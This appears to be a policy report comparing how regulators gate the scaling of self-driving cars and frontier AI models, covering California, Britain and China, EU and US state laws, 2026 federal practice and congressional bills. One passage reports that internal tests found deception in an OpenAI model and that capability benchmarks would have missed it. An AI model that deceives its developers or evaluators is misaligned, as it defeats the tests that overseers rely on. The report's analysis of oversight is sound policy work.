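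Much better evidence came after deployment. A 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, the cars had about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The estimate for serious injuries has a wide margin of error because there were so few of those crashes. The researchers work for Waymo, and comparisons with human drivers depend on how one adjusts for minor crashes that people never report.

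Waymo's record is still good evidence that the technology can be much safer than human drivers in ordinary city traffic. It covers more than a thousand times California's minimum mileage for a phase, but only about a fifth of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. It also concerns one company's system, so a new applicant could not rely on it, just as one developer of frontier models could not rely on another's record.

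A state that demanded this evidence in advance would have kept Waymo off the roads and so never obtained the evidence. California instead allowed limited deployment on modest evidence and kept the power to intervene. That is reasonable when a single failure usually harms only a few people and the regulator learns of failures quickly. In 2023, a case involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, tested the second condition.

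### The Cruise suspension

By August 2023, Cruise had a deployment permit from the DMV and was charging for night rides in part of San Francisco. On 10 August, the Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. San Francisco officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, voted in favour but conceded that the Commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

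A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

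Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. The department later said that staff had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned any further movement. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, but a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing all of it. Nobody told the officials about the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

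The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It left the permit for testing with a driver in place, so Cruise could have used that testing to work toward regaining the other permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

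In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for giving that regulator a false report. The total of about $2.1 million was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had invested. The suspension probably mattered far more than the penalties. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

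More test miles would probably not have prevented the crash. Cruise's cars had already driven several million miles without a driver, far more than California now requires, and it is very rare for a pedestrian to be trapped under a car after another driver hits them. A test designed around that situation could have exposed the fault. California's rules show how the fault can arise, because applicants must explain how a failing vehicle will stop safely, including by moving out of the traffic lanes where practicable. Pulling over is usually the right response, which may be why nobody had looked hard enough at the situations where it was not.

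The power to suspend worked, since the DMV used it to take every driverless Cruise car off California's roads 22 days after the crash. But for the first part of that period the DMV relied on an incomplete account from the company, and it learned the truth from another agency. A regulator with no such contact might have taken much longer to learn it.

The 2026 rules address some of these weaknesses. Vehicles must record at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the DMV may demand video and technical data about a crash. It can suspend a deployment permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information or its vehicles pose an "imminent hazard". The rules also formally allow the DMV to reduce a fleet or its hours, as it had asked Cruise to do in August 2023. If a company requests a hearing on an immediate suspension, the DMV must arrange one within 21 days, but the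 suspension remains in force in the meantime. In less urgent cases, the DMV must give 30 days' notice of action against a deployment permit. If the company requests a hearing and the DMV fails to hold one and reach a decision in time, the suspension is delayed.

Other problems emerged only after companies had their permits. Police could not ticket a car that had no driver, and in 2025 an officer in San Bruno could only report a Waymo's illegal U-turn to the company. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice that the company must pass on to the DMV. SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026) also describes a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights while they waited for human confirmation.

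The blackout showed why fleet size matters. Ten stalled cars are a nuisance, but hundreds stalling at once for the same reason can block ambulances across a city. A small test fleet would not reveal that problem, however many miles it drove. California's DMV now requires monthly reports of vehicles that get stuck during driverless testing, including whether several from one company blocked traffic within 50 metres of each other. It would have been natural to use those reports in a condition on fleet growth.

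### Vehicles outside the definition

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee behind the wheel, without applying for the testing permit that 20 other companies held. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Uber argued that the law did not apply to its cars because they still needed monitoring, and compared them to Teslas with driver assistance.

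The argument would have defeated the purpose of the law, though the wording gave it some support. A prototype needs supervision because nobody yet knows whether it can drive without it. If supervision exempted a vehicle, hardly any company would need a permit to test with a driver. The DMV ordered Uber to stop and, a week after the launch, revoked the registrations of its 16 cars.

Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona, which didn't require a testing permit like California's. It obtained a California permit in March 2017 but continued testing in Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in March 2018. The safety driver was watching a video on her phone. California's permit might not have prevented a similar crash, since it also relied on an attentive driver. The episode mainly shows that a state can enforce a permit requirement within its borders and still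 lose the testing, and the evidence it produces, to a neighbouring state.

The definition the California DMV adopted in 2026 rules out Uber's argument, because whether a person monitors the vehicle and takes over when necessary does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. The rules cover systems "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5 on the engineering body SAE International's scale. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 it needs no person within the conditions it was designed for, and at Level 5 it can drive itself anywhere.

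Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the company tells drivers to watch the road constantly. Tesla classifies it as Level 2 driver assistance, and the DMV has treated it that way. Customers can therefore use it on public roads without Tesla completing the test miles or filing a safety case. Tesla has also carried paying passengers in the San Francisco area under an ordinary permit for chauffeured transport, using cars that run the system with an employee at the wheel.

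This treatment is more defensible than Uber's claim, because a customer's Tesla is a finished product that needs a driver. But the boundary depends partly on what the manufacturer says about its system, and Tesla has long said it intends the same cars to drive themselves. A software update could bring a car much closer to Level 3 without changing its label.

According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department can classify a vehicle using a manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage. That would let it act on what a system does, regardless of how it is labeled. The adopted definition also omits a sentence expressly excluding driver-assistance systems, which appears in the department's marked-up January draft, *Express Terms, Article 3.7, Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). However, the definition still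 refers to vehicles capable of operating without monitoring, so Tesla would have a reasonable argument that a system needing constant supervision falls outside it.

California's DMV has been tougher on Tesla's advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled buyers, and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension. The DMV also forbids manufacturers to advertise a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the legal definition. This makes relabelling somewhat less attractive, because a company can't easily tell customers that a car drives itself while telling the regulator that it doesn't.

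### Britain and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it judges that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Act does not prescribe a number of test miles. The safety principles behind the decision must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

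A company must take continuing responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if it leads to a death or serious injury, so individual managers could risk prosecution if they handled a meeting with British officials as Cruise did with its regulators. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027 and to pilot passenger services earlier under a separate permit. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, a power San Francisco did not have in 2023.

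The Act is closer to a single approval than to a scale-up gate, because it does not require a company to complete a smaller deployment before a larger one. Officials could still ask for evidence from a smaller deployment when they assess an application.

China's scheme is closer to California's. Under national rules in force since September 2021, a company must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of autonomous driving on approved roads in the area concerned before it may carry passengers or goods there in a "demonstration application". During that testing, it must have no traffic violations and no accidents for which its vehicle was responsible. The distance is about an eightieth of California's 50,000 miles, but the rule includes a pass mark, which California's lacks. The pass mark is not very demanding, because even a poor system could drive 1,000 kilometres without an accident.

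Chinese cities add stages of their own. Beijing has let companies move the safety employee from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back, and finally out of the car. Each move makes it harder for a person to intervene, so the regulator can see how the system performs with slightly less human help before allowing the next move.

China has a separate pilot scheme for cars sold to the public. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models. One is for use in traffic jams at up to 50 kilometres per hour in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 in Beijing, both only on specified roads.

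## Rules and official practice for frontier models

California's permits and China's rules for demonstration driving make self-driving car companies wait for an official's decision. Almost no frontier model developer is legally required to wait for such a decision. In the EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release. China requires a regulator's acceptance before a public launch, but the regulator mostly examines the content of the model's outputs. The US federal government has no statute of either kind, but in 2026 it held back models from two companies.

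| Part of a gate | EU | China | California, New York and Illinois | US federal practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Development, release and use | Offering a service to the public in China | None that waits for a decision on safety | Early release to selected partners; once, general release |
| Trigger | 10^25 operations, or designation | A service that can sway public opinion | 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Cyber capability on a classified test |
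| Evidence | Model evaluations and a risk report | A security assessment, mainly of content | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Certifier | The developer | The internet regulator | The developer | Nobody in law; federal officials in practice |
| Standard of acceptance | The developer's own criteria | Pass rates on set tests | The developer's own framework | Unpublished |
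| Default rule | The step is lawful unless the Commission intervenes | The service stays off the market | The step is lawful | The step is lawful, though one developer waited |
| Ways out | Lighter treatment of similar models | Simpler registration for services built on an accepted model | Rewriting the framework | Declining to take part |

### The EU leaves the decision to the developer

Articles 51 to 55 of the EU's AI Act set out duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 51 determines which models are classified as carrying systemic risk, and Article 52 sets the procedure for notifying the Commission, contesting the classification and designating models. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation.

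Article 53 covers general-purpose models of any size, with some exemptions for open-source ones. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative there before putting a model on the market. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure.

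None of these articles requires a developer to wait for anyone to accept its evidence. A developer that released a model without assessing its risks would break Article 55, but it would not have needed an official's approval before the release.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't must show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

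Under the safety chapter, signatories commit to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The developer must first write down how it will make that judgement. For each kind of risk, it defines tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, and states what would make the risk at each tier acceptable. For biological weapons, a low tier might cover a model that repeats textbook material, and a higher one a model that guides a novice through the difficult stages. The developer then tests the model, allows a margin for what the tests may have missed, and compares the result with its criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold the model back.

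This commitment has nearly every part of a scale-up gate. It covers development and internal use as well as release, and it requires lighter tests at intermediate points, which the developer may define by training compute, elapsed time or number of users. But the developer sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by release, or up to 15 working days later if it has sent an interim version, and doesn't need a reply before going ahead.

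Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The evaluators can't block a release. The Act doesn't require outside evaluation, and CSIS describes the question as controversial in both Europe and the United States.

The Code still constrains a company more than its own policy does. A company can weaken its policy whenever it likes, but a signatory that ignored its own criteria would find it harder to persuade the Commission that it had complied with Article 55. CSIS finds that the EU's rules also cover more models than the American state laws do, and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

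### Credit for an earlier model

The Code also has a rule about evidence from one model to the next. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already been through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The signatory must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if it built that model itself. There are three conditions:

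- The new model must not raise materially different ways for the harm to come about.
- It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- The signatory must know of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The main benefit is that the signatory then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. A minor update, or a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, would usually qualify. A much larger model would usually fail to meet the benchmark condition, so it would go through the full process. This sensibly directs scrutiny at large changes, and it resembles METR's practice of keeping a judgement until something relevant changes.

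The third condition is the weak one because it depends on what the developer knows. Capability benchmarks, for example, would not necessarily have revealed the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra through internal tests. A less careful developer could have skipped such tests, known of no difference, and claimed the lighter treatment in good faith. The rule would be safer if it required a minimum set of behavioural tests before a developer could claim similarity.

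### What the Commission can do after release

The duties in Articles 53 to 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as scheduled, although the EU postponed its separate duties for high-risk systems.

The Commission can now demand documents from a provider. If these aren't enough to determine whether the provider complies, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce that risk. It can also tell a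 provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Act describes these measures as requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

These are stop orders, so their value depends on how quickly the Commission can issue them. Before it acts, it has to notice a problem, gather information, perhaps run an evaluation, and hear the provider. It may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could easily take months, and the model would normally remain on the market in the meantime.

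In the EU, developers decide for themselves whether a model passes evaluation before release, and the regulator can order a stop afterward. This should work tolerably well for a developer that tests honestly and keeps control of its model. To create a full scale-up gate, the EU would need to require that the AI Office accept the model report before release, at least for models that don't qualify for the lighter treatment. The report, the criteria and the regulator already exist, but the AI Office would need many more expert staff.

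### China's filing before public launch

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials take this to include most public chatbots.

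For filing, the Measures rely on an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gives a provider ten working days after launch to file. In practice, the regulator requires a generative AI filing to be accepted before launch. The provider applies to the regulator's provincial office, officials try out the model, and the national office makes the final decision. A service can't lawfully open to the public without a filing number, so delay by the regulator keeps it off the market.

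A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets pass marks for the assessment, and a later national standard builds on it. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it ought to refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those in a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit discourages providers from passing the other tests with a model that refuses almost everything.

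These pass marks make the Chinese standard more precise than the European one, but they measure different risks. The document lists 31, many of them concerning political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights. A 90% pass rate allows 100 unacceptable answers in every 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate replies but provides almost no evidence about whether a model could help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

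China requires official approval before public launch, and by default the provider waits until it is granted. There is only one approval stage, and the provider doesn't have to show results from an earlier model or a smaller launch. Earlier evidence helps only when a company builds its service on a model someone else has already filed, in which case it can usually use a simpler registration with the local office. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services don't cover training a larger model or using it inside the company if the developer offers no service to the public.

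China's newer rules for human-like services, in force since 15 July 2026, come closer to regulating scale. These services, such as AI companions, imitate a person's character and way of thinking and interact with users emotionally. User numbers can trigger a security assessment, as can the launch of a service or a major change to its functions. The regulator's December 2025 draft set the thresholds at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

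The draft's two thresholds, one million registrations and 100,000 active users, would catch different services. An app that many people try once might reach a million registrations with few regular users, while a niche companion app could have 100,000 devoted users. The niche app may well be the greater worry for a rule about emotional dependence, so a lower threshold for active users makes sense.

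A user threshold works as a gate only if the service stops growing when it reaches the threshold. China's 2018 rules on security assessments for online services require a report before launch, but after a large rise in users they allow 30 working days to submit one. If human-like services get the same deadline, a popular one could multiply its audience before any official read the report. To make the threshold a gate, the law would have to bar the service from adding users beyond it until the regulator had accepted the assessment. That would be easy to enforce, because a company can close registration at once.

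Some people close to Chinese policy want the rules to cover more serious dangers. In a November 2026 report written with staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, the World Internet Conference recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and remain able to roll back or shut down a system. The recommendations aren't binding, and the report isn't presented as any institution's position. But China could add such tests faster than a country with no approval process, because its regulator already examines models before launch.

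### Three state laws built on disclosure

American states have chosen a lighter approach. The first serious attempt, California's S.B. 1047, would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a covered model down completely before training it. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a working group instead. The California Legislature's analysis of its successor, S.B. 53, describes the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

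California's S.B. 53 became law in September 2025. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The developer must also publish a summary of the assessments for each new or substantially modified model "before, or concurrently with" its release.

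That last phrase lets a developer publish the summary and release the model at the same time, so the law doesn't require a wait between the two. The state doesn't review the summary before release, and the law sets no level of risk that would block release.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

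| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Optional | Not required | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
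| Statement on file before operating | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine, first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine, later violations | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

All three laws also require a large developer to follow its own framework. This comes close to creating a gate, because a company that has promised not to release a certain kind of model breaks the law by releasing one. But the company writes the framework and can change it, though it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

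Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until outside testers confirm that its safeguards hold, and the testers then break them. If the company releases the model anyway, California can fine it up to $1 million. But if it first amends the framework to drop the condition, it can release the model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. It couldn't hide the decision entirely, since the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires a summary of the assessment. The company would suffer embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, but no regulator would have had a chance to block the release.

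The fines add little pressure to comply. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to pay it. A laboratory that spends heavily but has revenue below that threshold is exempt from most of the duties. It still has to publish basic facts about each frontier model, such as its intended uses, but it doesn't have to publish a risk assessment.

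The state laws produce information that a state would need if it later required approval for larger training runs or wider deployment. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. California also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation. A state that began requiring approval would start with several years of frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries, though for now it can mostly only read them.

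### What became of New York's ban

New York came closest to a prohibition. The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, the RAISE Act as introduced, would have barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

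The bill's ban on deployment would have covered most internal use as well, because its definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of the model, except as reasonably necessary for training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company about to become a large developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol before it began training. The bill would also have required an annual independent audit and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Fines could have reached 5% of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 15% for later ones, so a company that had spent $2 billion on compute could have been fined up to $100 million the first time.

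Before passing the bill in June 2025, the legislature removed the audit but kept the ban. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* shows that the ban was still in the text Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. The law firm noted that the Act did not define an "unreasonable risk", which left the definition to later regulation or litigation.

Hochul had already agreed with legislators to change the law. She made her signature conditional on amendments, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the amending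 bill appeared on 6 January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and that she signed it on 27 March.

The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a version of California's law, effective 1 January 2027. The new article does not contain the ban or mention injunctions. The law signed in December was due to take effect after 90 days, on 19 March, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week before its repeal.

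The governor had a point about specificity. The original Act barred developers from creating an unreasonable risk, but it didn't specify how to measure one or appoint anyone to judge it beforehand. A developer would have judged the risk itself and learned only after the release whether the attorney general agreed, so the ban wasn't a full scale-up gate either. The legislature could have answered the objection by naming tests and a certifier. Instead it removed the prohibition, and with it the power under the Act to ask a court to stop a dangerous release.

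The amended Act has one requirement that resembles a licence. From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes no information about the model's safety. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

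The new office can also make rules to implement the Act, which mentions only reporting and publication as possible additions. These rules might add useful reporting requirements, but the office would probably exceed its authority if it used them to hold back a model until it had approved the evidence.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois went further by making the audit compulsory. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says this duty has no equivalent in California or New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

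The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version printed before final passage, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

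No model has to wait for the audit, which covers a company's compliance over the year. A developer may release several models between audits, and a bad report doesn't bar the next release. The auditor checks the company mainly against its own framework, so a developer that promised little in its framework could receive a good report.

The auditor's independence is also a problem because the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois has adopted none of the reforms from the Gujarat experiment, such as random assignment of auditors and payment from a central fund. It does ban payment that depends on the audit's result, which removes the crudest pressure, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

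The Illinois law may still matter for later gates because it should create demand for auditors who understand frontier models. A legislature could then require an audit of a particular model before its release, with less concern about who would do it. The legislature would also have to change what auditors assess, from whether the developer followed its framework to whether the model is safe enough.

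CSIS concludes from these laws that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those close to existing industry practice have passed. That is a fair description so far, but it covers only a few years, and nearly all of those decisions came before the federal government began to intervene in releases itself.

### The federal government in 2026

The Trump administration began the year opposed to regulating frontier models. Its attitude changed in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which such models would go through a process and be released once "proven safe". CAISI, the government's testing body, also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft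 and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of the order and had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry figures. Mitchell describes the May draft as broader than the order Trump finally signed, whereas Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, however, says the government had earlier considered a 90-day review, which the final order cut to 30 days.

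The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it.

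The order uses tested capability as its trigger, while the EU and the states rely mainly on training compute. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't judge how good it is.

Access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. This limited release may come weeks before general release. On its face, the order does not make either release conditional on evaluation. It sets no standard for the model to meet and no consequence if officials dislike what they find. It also says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

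Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS says the directive blocked access by non-US citizens. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says it removed the models from public access. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were American, because it could then comply only by blocking everyone. The restriction ended on 30 June.

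This was a stop order, and it shows how quickly such an order can work when a developer still controls its model. It also shows the limits of using a power designed for another purpose. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are well suited to keeping a model from foreigners but are a clumsy way to require better safeguards or further tests.

While the restriction was in force, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 and had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June it launched the model only as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad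 release.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. On 29 September, the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, and sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't require companies to hold back a model until the auditor approves it.

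### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together have created a licensing system without a statute. It says the president now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. None of the steps would be a licence on its own, but after the government had taken one company's models off the market, the next company could hardly treat a request as optional. Mondaq suggests, more mildly, that participation may prove close to mandatory because a developer that refuses risks reputational damage and national security scrutiny.

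The think tank's other main complaint is secrecy. It warns that without published rules, a president could approve a friend's model and hold back a critic's, or give one political party early access and deny it to the other. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. These abuses are hypothetical, although the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply chain risk. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos itself may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

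The order's text supports the view that the system is voluntary. Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), interprets the disclaimer of any licensing power as confirming the administration's commitment to working with industry. OpenAI agreed to a request, and it would have faced no legal penalty for launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. A developer may also have its own good reasons to cooperate, since the government can test a model against classified intelligence and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals before attackers obtain the model.

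The licensing argument seems stronger for those weeks in June and July. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the action against Anthropic, while that restriction still applied, and changed a planned launch in response. GPT-5.6 then stayed in limited preview until officials cleared it, so for that one model the default was to wait for approval, as it is for a new drug. But one export restriction and one delayed launch are weak evidence of a lasting system. OpenAI's dealings with the government over Astra later that summer look more voluntary, since OpenAI slowed that model under its own framework.

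The federal practice is a poor scale-up gate, even if it is effective. Nobody outside the government knows what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet, or whether officials learned anything from the limited preview before they allowed the wider release. If they did, the episode was a real scale-up gate, because the small release supplied evidence for the larger one; otherwise, it only delayed the wider release by 12 days.

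The informality can also hurt developers. By its terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose model officials kept for 60 days could not use the order to enforce the 30-day limit, and it would have no formal refusal to appeal. A statute could supply the missing standard, deadline and appeal, and bills before Congress would give federal review a statutory basis. They would also affect the state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that a reworked FRONTIER Act would override only those state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one.

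## Bills before the US Congress

In 2026 federal officials used export controls and informal requests to hold back frontier models, because no statute gave them a procedure for doing so. Several members of Congress want to create one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have circulated their own proposals. None of these proposals had become law by early December. They differ mainly on whether a developer must wait for officials to act or may go ahead unless the government finds grounds to stop it.

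A dash in the table marks a point that press accounts of a proposal leave open.

| Proposal | Step | Trigger | Evidence | Certifier | Standard | Default rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Release | An advanced AI model | Evaluation by independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | — | Release stays barred | — |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | The most advanced development, for a time; superintelligence, for good | How advanced the system is | None that a developer could offer | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Rules that the department has yet to write | Development stays paused | Reportedly severe |
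| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Internal use and release; growth beyond set bounds | A frontier model | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Department | Federal safety standards | Probably lawful unless the Secretary blocks it | Civil penalties |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Release, including after a substantial modification | A "covered" foundation model | Access to the model; information on training and tests | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The agency's recommendations | Lawful once the deadline passes | — |
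| OpenAI's June blueprint | Public release | The most capable models | Evaluation by CAISI | Nobody; CAISI only advises | None that binds | Lawful once the deadline passes | None for release after the deadline |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Release | 10^26 operations | Participation in Energy Department tests | Nobody; the department only tests | Taking part | Barred until the developer takes part | At least $1 million a day |
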